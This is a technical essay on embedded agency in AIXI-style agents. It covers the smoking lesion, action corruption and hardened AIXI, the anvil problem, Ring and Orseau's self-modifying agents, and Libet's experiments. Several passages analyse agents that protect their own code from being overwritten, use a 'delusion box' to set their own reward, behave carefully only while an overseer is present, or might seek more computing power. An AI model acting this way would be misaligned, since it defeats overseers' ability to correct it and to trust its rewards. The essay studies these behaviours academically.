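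The agent's preference for simple hypotheses may help. Suppose that under one remaining hypothesis the agent acts differently but the payoffs are as usual, while another adds a disaster and takes ten more bits to describe. The first starts with about a thousand times the weight of the second. But a hypothesis that combines a faulty agent with a disaster might sometimes be the simpler one, and no theorem rules this out.

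Wyeth does find that the agent's estimated value for each action converges to the true value if something outside the agent's choice always has at least a fixed chance of replacing its action with any other, and if machines with the reflective oracle can compute the whole arrangement. Wyeth acknowledges that assuming such replacements effectively builds in exploration.

### The smoking lesion

In the smoking-lesion problem, fuller self-knowledge can improve a choice. Suppose that smoking doesn't cause cancer. A lesion causes cancer, and it also tends to cause a desire to smoke. Smokers therefore get cancer more often, although giving up smoking would protect nobody. Here are 1,000 imaginary people, half of whom have the lesion:

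| | Lesion | No lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Desire to smoke, smokes | 360 | 90 |
| Desire to smoke, abstains | 40 | 10 |
| No desire, smokes | 10 | 40 |
| No desire, abstains | 90 | 360 |

Of the 500 smokers, 370 (74 per cent) have the lesion, compared with 130 (26 per cent) of the 500 who abstain. Suppose an agent that resembles these people gains 10 units from smoking and loses 100 from cancer, and that the lesion always leads to cancer. An agent that follows evidential decision theory values smoking at 10 − 74 = −64 and abstaining at −26, so it abstains. It gives up 10 units for evidence that it doesn't have the lesion, even though abstaining can't change whether it does. An agent that follows causal decision theory uses the same 50 per cent chance of a lesion for both actions, so it values smoking at −40 and abstaining at −50, and smokes.

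The philosopher Ellery Eells and others replied that the evidential agent goes wrong because it hasn't taken its own desires into account. Their reply is known as the tickle defence, because the desire is like a tickle that the agent can feel. Suppose the agent notices that it wants to smoke. Among people with that desire, 360 of the 450 who smoke have the lesion, as do 40 of the 50 who abstain, which is 80 per cent in both groups. Once the agent knows it has the desire, its action is no further evidence about the lesion. It now values smoking at −70 and abstaining at −80, so it smokes, as the causal agent does.

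The defence works only if the agent knows what it wants but not what it will do. If everyone with the desire smoked, the second row of the table would be empty, and the chance of a lesion given desire and abstention would be zero divided by zero. An agent that knows its desires and its exact decision rule can face the same problem. More self-knowledge therefore helps this agent until it can deduce its action, after which it can no longer compare the chance of a lesion if it smokes with the chance if it abstains.

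The lesion might also affect the action other than through the desire. Suppose that among people with the desire, 95 per cent of those with the lesion smoke, but only 60 per cent of those without it. The chance of a lesion is then 86 per cent for those who smoke and 33 per cent for those who abstain, so an evidential agent that knows its desire will still abstain. Eells answered that the agent can also observe which way it is leaning as it deliberates, and take that into account before it acts. This works only if every influence of the lesion shows up in something the agent can observe.

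Some philosophers reach the same choice without the tickle. Liu and Price quote an earlier statement by Price that agents treat their free actions as independent of everything except the effects of those actions. Smoking would then be no evidence of the lesion, whatever the agent knew about its desires. AIXI treats its actions this way by construction, as does an agent that follows Ortega's rule, but self-reflective AIXI counts its actions as evidence and would need the tickle. Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, also holds that deliberating agents can create evidence about their actions that outweighs earlier correlations, but concludes that Newcomb problems, in which an action indicates a good outcome without causing it, are real counterexamples to evidential decision theory.

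The most serious objection is that the desire may be hidden from introspection. An agent that can't observe its desire has to use the earlier figures of 74 and 26 per cent, so it abstains. Even fairly good introspection isn't enough to change this. Suppose the agent's internal report of its desire is right 90 per cent of the time, with errors that don't depend on the lesion or on what the agent does. If the report indicates a desire, the chance of a lesion is about 79 per cent if the agent smokes and 50 per cent if it abstains, because abstaining suggests that the report was wrong. The agent values smoking at about −69 and abstaining at −50, so it abstains. With these numbers, the agent smokes only if the report is right at least about 98 per cent of the time.

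The philosopher David Lewis accepted that the tickle defence works for a fully rational agent, if being rational includes knowing one's own mind. But he thought decision theory should also apply to agents who lack this self-knowledge.

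## How can gaps in self-knowledge let an agent act without knowing it?

The agent in the smoking-lesion problem may not know why it wants to smoke, but it knows that it is smoking. Other gaps in self-knowledge can leave an agent unaware of both its action and the reason for it.

An unconscious action here means an effect that an agent produces but its self-model does not represent as its own act. Like Schmidhuber's definition of consciousness, this definition concerns access to information, not felt experience. It covers side effects of thinking, such as heat, that the agent never counted among its actions, and choices that something alters before they take effect. In a weaker sense, it also covers acts that the agent knows about but whose causes it can't inspect. Heat and altered choices both involve a side-channel, which is any way the agent and the world can affect each other outside the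 official actions and percepts.

### Heat from thinking

*Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) describes the Heating Up game, in which an agent faces a box of ten prizes. It can take one prize, for a reward of 1, or crack the box open and take all ten, for a reward of 10. To crack the box, it must reverse a hash, a scrambling function that is easy to compute but takes an enormous amount of work to undo. The box also contains a thermometer and destroys all the prizes if the agent gets too hot. An agent that overheats while trying to reverse the hash therefore gets a reward of 0, even if it then decides to take just one prize.

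No environment in Hutter's framework can represent this game, because an environment there receives only a history and an action. Suppose two agents have the same history and both crack the box. One has the answer stored in its code, while the other calculates it and overheats. The first should get 10 and the second 0, but the environment receives the same inputs from both. The extended environments of Alexander and colleagues, which also depend on the agent's policy, can't represent the game either, because the reward depends on how the agent's program arrives at its actions, and the two agents could have the same policy.

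Wyeth thinks the example is poor. An approximation of AIXI that controls which calculations its hardware runs will learn what tends to follow from them. If it doesn't control them, the test is unfair, though the agent could still learn from similar cases that it is about to heat up. That seems right about prediction, since the agent would learn to expect trouble after a few boxes were destroyed. But the agent can predict heat without recognising that it caused it. If "calculate for longer" isn't one of its official actions, the agent receives the heat as a percept, like a change in the weather, without the label that Bennett's attribution result requires.

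### A robot in a radioactive room

Wyeth suggests a harder version, in which the heat disturbs the agent's hardware and makes it take actions it didn't intend. Samuel Alexander proposed a simpler case, a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site. In some rooms the radiation is strong enough to flip bits in the robot's memory and make it misbehave.

Suppose the robot earns 0.5 for a shift in an ordinary room. It earns 1 for clearing a radioactive room properly, but the radiation makes it misbehave there four times in five, and then it earns nothing. A shift in the radioactive room is therefore worth 0.2 on average. Ordinary AIXI would value that shift at 1 and keep returning to the room.

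AIXI makes this mistake however much it learns. Its history shows that clearing debris earned 1 and knocking over shelves earned 0, so it correctly concludes that it should clear debris. It then assumes that it will do so next time because, as Wyeth puts it, AIXI does not predict its own decisions, "it plans them". It uses the many times it knocked over shelves as evidence of what that action earns, but not of what it will do next.

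Wyeth calls this action corruption. Knocking over shelves is an unconscious action for the robot, even though it has a record of doing so, because none of AIXI's hypotheses connects that record with a fault in the machine that chooses its actions.

### Recomputing the choice

With Hutter, Wyeth devised a remedy, which Wyeth now calls hardened AIXI, after the practice of hardening electronics against radiation. The agent ignores the record of what it did and works out what it would have chosen. It starts from an empty history and calculates AIXI's first choice. It adds the first percept it actually received, calculates the second choice, and so on up to the present. Writing $\pi$ for AIXI's policy, with ties broken in some fixed way, the recomputed choices are

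$$a^*_t=\pi(a^*_1e_1\ldots a^*_{t-1}e_{t-1})$$

The agent then acts as AIXI would after a history made of these choices and the real percepts.

Suppose the left button of the noiseless two-button box gives a reward of 1 and the right button gives nothing, but someone has crossed the wires, so choosing either button presses the other. AIXI starts out believing that left is probably good. It chooses left, which presses right and gives no reward. Its record now shows that right gave no reward, which supports its belief about left, so it keeps choosing left and never gets a reward. Hardened AIXI recomputes its choice as left and sees that no reward followed. It concludes that right is the better choice and gets a reward of 1 on every later turn, because choosing right presses left.

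The general result uses a corruption rule $f$, which gives the probability that action $a'$ takes effect when the agent has chosen $a$. The rule may depend on the history so far. If $h'$ is the history of what really happened, the corrupted policy is

$$(f\circ\pi)(a'\mid h')=\sum_a f(a'\mid h',a)\,\pi(a\mid h')$$

One can also regard the corruption as part of the world. Let $\mu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$ be the probability that environment $\mu$ produces the percepts $e_{1:t}$ in response to the actions $a_{1:t}$. The environment with the corruption built in is

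$$\mu_f(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_{a'_{1:t}}\mu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a'_{1:t})\prod_{i=1}^{t}f(a'_i\mid h'_{<i},a_i)$$

In this environment the choice itself counts as the action, and everything that happens to it afterwards belongs to the world. Write $\pi_H$ for the policy of hardened AIXI. The equivalence theorem is that, for every sequence of percepts,

$$\Pr(e_{1:t}\mid\mu,\;f\circ\pi_H)=\Pr(e_{1:t}\mid\mu_f,\;\pi)$$

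The left side describes hardened AIXI acting in the original environment, where its actions are corrupted. The right side describes ordinary AIXI acting without interference in a world that contains the corruption. The percepts, and so the expected rewards, are the same in both cases. This is because, for any given percepts, hardened AIXI makes the choices $a^*$ regardless of what its body did, so summing over everything its body might have done gives the definition of $\mu_f$. Ordinary AIXI makes the same choices when it receives those percepts in $\mu_f$.

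The theorem doesn't guarantee that hardened AIXI does better than ordinary AIXI. Suppose the wires are sound, but a fault swaps the buttons one time in five. Both agents choose left first, the fault strikes and neither gets a reward. If each considers only the two hypotheses about the box, ordinary AIXI sees that the right button went down, so it chooses left again and has a 0.8 chance of a reward. Hardened AIXI ignores this useful information about what its body did. It knows only that choosing left brought no reward, so it switches to right and has a 0.2 chance. Both sides of the theorem give the percepts "nothing, then 1" a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

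The agent can recover the information if its percepts include an image of its actions, for example from a camera pointed at its own arm. It can then compare the choice it recomputes with the movement it sees. In the box with the occasional fault, it would find that it chose left but saw right go down, so the missing reward would not be evidence against left. The robot would find that its choices match the movements it sees in ordinary rooms but differ from them four times in five in the radioactive one. It would therefore value that room at 0.2 and stay out.

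The comparison can mislead the agent because the recomputed choice may not match the one it originally made. The recomputation relies on remembered percepts, and Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, point out that a real agent's memory is part of the environment, which can change it. If radiation alters a stored percept, the agent may recompute a choice it never made. A real machine also only approximates AIXI, and a better approximation may disagree with what a worse one decided. An agent that received a faster processor could see that its old mistakes differ from what it would now choose and wrongly attribute them to corruption. Wyeth raises the possibility that such an agent would seek more computing power to prevent the supposed corruption, but has not proved this.

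Self-reflective AIXI, which predicts its own later actions from its record, needs no such remedy for the radioactive room. It learns that it tends to misbehave there and takes this into account before it enters. It also still chooses well when a fault occasionally replaces its chosen action with a random one, since the action it wants is still the best one to choose. If its choice has no influence on what happens, every choice is equally good. The agent does worse with crossed wires, because it evaluates the presses themselves, prefers left, and chooses left, which makes it press right. Wyeth considers this reasonable, because a decision theory should identify the action we want if we have control.

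### Would AIXI drop an anvil on its own head?

The best-known argument about AIXI's view of itself is that an embodied AIXI might, out of curiosity, drop an anvil on the computer that runs it, because none of its hypotheses include the possibility that this could stop it from thinking. Bensinger (2014) makes this argument in *The Problem with AIXI*, through a dialogue with Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI.

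Xia first proposes to give AIXI more access to itself through a scanner that passes over its transistors and reports their states as percepts. Bensinger replies that AIXI could predict the scanner's output perfectly and still assume that its future actions will follow from its present memories, because its formula does. Introspection would then give the agent all the information about its hardware, but the agent would have no hypothesis in which that hardware does its thinking.

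Xia then suggests punishing AIXI a little whenever it gets close to danger. *The Problem with AIXI* gives three objections. The agent would learn what its programmers believe is deadly, which may differ from what is actually deadly. It might put up with small punishments to find out whether there is a large reward at the bottom of a cliff. And it might notice that punishments come only when a person's hand is near the button, so it would have no reason to be careful after the person left.

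Bensinger also argues that AIXI can hardly predict its own death, because after a long and varied life, the simplest program that fits its experience will normally be one that produces more experience. In the shorter version of the dialogue, Xia replies that a predictor that has seen 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 should expect 2 and then zeros forever. Bensinger accepts this but doubts that an agent's life before a fatal jump would be so orderly.

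It could be orderly if the agent had several bodies. A commenter on the dialogue imagines one AIXI running on machines that are in different places and share their data. Each time someone destroys a machine, the agent loses its percepts and control there. After losing five of its ten machines one by one, it has a series much like Xia's and good reason to expect no percepts or control after losing the tenth. In another comment, Wyeth notes that AIXI's prior already gives some probability to histories that end.

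Hutter has always maintained that the anvil will not be a problem in practice. According to a comment by Wyeth on Bensinger's post, Hutter thinks an agent will form a self-model by watching itself act. A person writing can see the words appear and the hand holding the pen. AIXI would find patterns in such images and so build a model of its hardware, except perhaps for the part that produces and stores its actions.

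The dispute is about that exception. Ordinary AIXI would learn from watching its hand that a crushed hand can't hold a pen, and it would protect the hand. But suppose an engineer puts an electrode into the processor and the hand writes the wrong word. Ordinary AIXI learns what happens when someone writes that word and plans to write the right one next time. Wyeth and Hutter disagreed for some time before they found that they were assuming different rules for what AIXI does after an action it would not have chosen. Bensinger's criticism holds under the obvious rule, in which AIXI continues from the recorded actions. Hutter's reply is much stronger if AIXI recomputes its choices instead.

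Hardened AIXI could learn about the anvil from harmless experiments in which engineers interfere with its processor in small, reversible ways while it watches its own hand. It would find that physical changes to the processor alter its actions in lawful ways, and the simplest extension of those laws is that an anvil would alter its actions permanently. Unlike Xia's punishments, these laws would still hold after the engineers left. The argument is informal and assumes a very good approximation of AIXI. The agent would believe that damage to the processor prevents its choices from taking effect, which is enough to make it avoid anvils, but it would never come to believe that the processor makes those choices.

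Bensinger wrote to a commenter that his criticism would be very wrong if AIXI started without a conception of death but eventually arrived at one. Hardened AIXI comes close to meeting this condition, but it is a modified agent, and it arrives at a fear of losing control of its body rather than a conception of death.

### Agents whose code the world can rewrite

A more direct approach is to put the possibility of damage into the definition of the agent. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, keep the agent's code inside the environment, which can read it and overwrite it. At each step an external, infinitely fast device runs whatever code it finds there. The agent's percept includes its current code, $c$. It values an action by

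$$v(h,a)=\sum_{o}\rho(o\mid h,a)\,\big[\,w\,u(h')+v(h',c(h'))\,\big]$$

where $\rho$ is its prior belief about the world, $o$ the next percept, $h'$ the history extended by $a$ and $o$, $u$ the utility and $w$ a weight for how far ahead the step lies. The important term is $c(h')$, the action that the code will choose if the agent is then running code $c$. AIXI has a maximum in that place.

Suppose an agent has ten steps left and a choice of two actions at each step. One gives a reward of 1 but leads the environment to replace the agent's code with a program that gets no reward. The other gives 0.6 and leaves the code alone. AIXI would plan to take the first action every time and expect a total reward of 10. An agent of Ring and Orseau's kind that knew this environment would expect a total of only 1 from taking the first action now. It would instead protect its code by taking the second action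 for nine steps, then take the first on the last step, when losing its code no longer reduces its reward, for an expected total of 6.4.

Such an agent still has to learn which actions are dangerous. Ring and Orseau describe a survival agent, whose utility is 1 whenever its code is the original and 0 otherwise. If an action once led to the deletion of its code for one step, the agent may never try that action again, and it would then have no way to discover that the environment had become harmless.

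Full access to its own code also doesn't keep an agent in touch with the world. Ring and Orseau add a "delusion box", a device that lets the agent rewrite its percepts before it receives them. An agent that maximises reward can set its reward to 1 forever. If $p$ is its probability that the box exists and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without using it, using the box is worth more than $p$. Not using it is worth less than $p\bar r+(1-p)$. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

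$$p>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

which is two thirds if $\bar r$ is one half. From then on its only remaining concern is to stay intact. Ring and Orseau show, for a special case in which the only other possible code is a program that always gets zero reward, that the optimal reward-maximiser behaves exactly like the optimal survival agent.

The reward-maximiser can alter only its reward and still see what it does. An agent whose goal is to receive certain observations, or to predict its observations correctly, has to replace those observations. It then no longer perceives how its later actions affect the world, so it has created its own gap in self-knowledge. Only a knowledge-seeking agent has a lasting reason not to use the box, because it learns nothing about the outside world from percepts it made itself.

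Orseau and Ring later went further with a model in which the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the world. Wyeth and Hutter agree that this seems to capture every problem of being embedded, but they doubt that a theory of intelligence with so few assumptions is useful.

### Decisions that others can predict

The definition of a universal agent clearly separates its choices from their effects, but people have no such clear boundary, and Wyeth asks what would count as a person's official actions. We hear our words and see our hands, but these are images of our actions, which arrive with everything else we perceive. The true actions might be the conscious decisions that come first, but Wyeth points to experiments that predict such decisions before people know they have made them. Wyeth suggests that perhaps memory stores only the images, and we reconstruct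 our decisions afterwards, much as hardened AIXI does. Wyeth calls this argument far from rigorous.

The neuroscientist Benjamin Libet and his colleagues published the best-known of these experiments in 1983. Participants watched a spot move round a clock face once every 2.56 seconds and flexed a wrist or finger whenever they felt like it. Afterwards they reported where the spot had been when they first felt the urge to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow change in voltage that comes before voluntary movements and becomes visible when researchers average many trials. For movements that the participants had not planned, the readiness potential began about 550 milliseconds before the muscle became active, and the reported urge came about 200 milliseconds before. Libet concluded that the brain begins to prepare the act about a third of a second before the person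 is aware of wanting to act, though he thought the person could still veto it.

In 2012 Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene suggested a different explanation. Brain activity drifts up and down at random, and when nothing else determines when to move, a person moves once the drift crosses a threshold. Researchers average the recordings leading up to each movement, so they include only stretches that end in a crossing, and the average rises steadily. Similarly, if you add 1 for heads, subtract 1 for tails and keep only the stretches of coin flips that end when the total first reaches 10, their average climbs towards 10, although every flip was fair. Schurger and his colleagues also played sounds at random moments and asked people to move as soon as they heard one. The fastest responses tended to come when the voltage had already drifted in the direction of the readiness potential.

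If they are right, the decision comes when the activity crosses the threshold, much closer to the time of the reported urge than the start of the readiness potential is. Libet's timings then don't show that people decide long before they know it. But random drift that nobody can feel still helps determine when the person moves. So the evidence for unconscious decisions is weak, but there is still evidence for acts with causes that the agent can't inspect. An agent with a reflective oracle is in a similar position when two buttons are tied, because it has no reason for its press that it could have looked up.

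### From a gap to an unconscious action

A gap in self-knowledge can lead to unconscious action only if what the self-model leaves out affects what the agent does. Carlson's machine can't know which program it is, but that gap doesn't have to make it act unconsciously, because all it does is print sentences, and it can know every sentence it prints.

The eight-bit machine from earlier makes this exact. Let $s$ be its complete state, $m(s)$ its self-model in that state and $E(s)$ some effect it has on the world. The self-model is bound to miss something about the effect if there are two states with

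$$m(s)=m(s')\quad\text{but}\quad E(s)\neq E(s')$$

A three-bit self-model has eight forms, so if the machine has 256 states, each form stands for 32 of them on average. If the button that the machine presses depends only on those three bits, the self-model can represent every press correctly, even though it can't distinguish all the states. Now suppose that in one of the 32 states that share a form, the machine also draws enough current to disturb a nearby radio. The self-model can't distinguish that state from the other 31, so it can't represent when the disturbance happens. If all 256 states drew different amounts of current, eight forms couldn't represent all the differences. The counting argument therefore implies unconscious effects only if the hardware has different effects in states that the self-model can't distinguish. This is plausible for physical machines, whose memory and processing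 affect their power use, but most such effects are too small to matter.

An agent can also act without knowing it even if it knows all of its own code and state. Soares cites an experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, who used a trial-and-error search modelled on evolution to design a circuit that would oscillate regularly. The resulting circuit used the tracks on its motherboard as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A complete wiring diagram would not have revealed this to anyone who didn't know the computers were there. Likewise, an agent could know every bit of its memory without knowing that its processor was transmitting, because the effect also depends on the agent's surroundings.

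Better access can reveal an unconscious action without giving the agent control over it. A robot that could observe each bit as radiation flipped it would know exactly why its arm was about to hit the shelves. But it couldn't stop the arm if the radiation had also cut the connection between its decisions and its arm. The knowledge is useful earlier, at the door, when the robot can still decide not to go in.

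Introspection can even cause the effect the agent is checking for. Suppose the box in the Heating Up game destroys its prizes once the agent has run 1,000 steps of calculation, and the agent needs 600 steps to crack it. If the agent repeats each step to check what its processor is doing, it needs 1,200 steps, so the box destroys the ten prizes the agent would otherwise have won.
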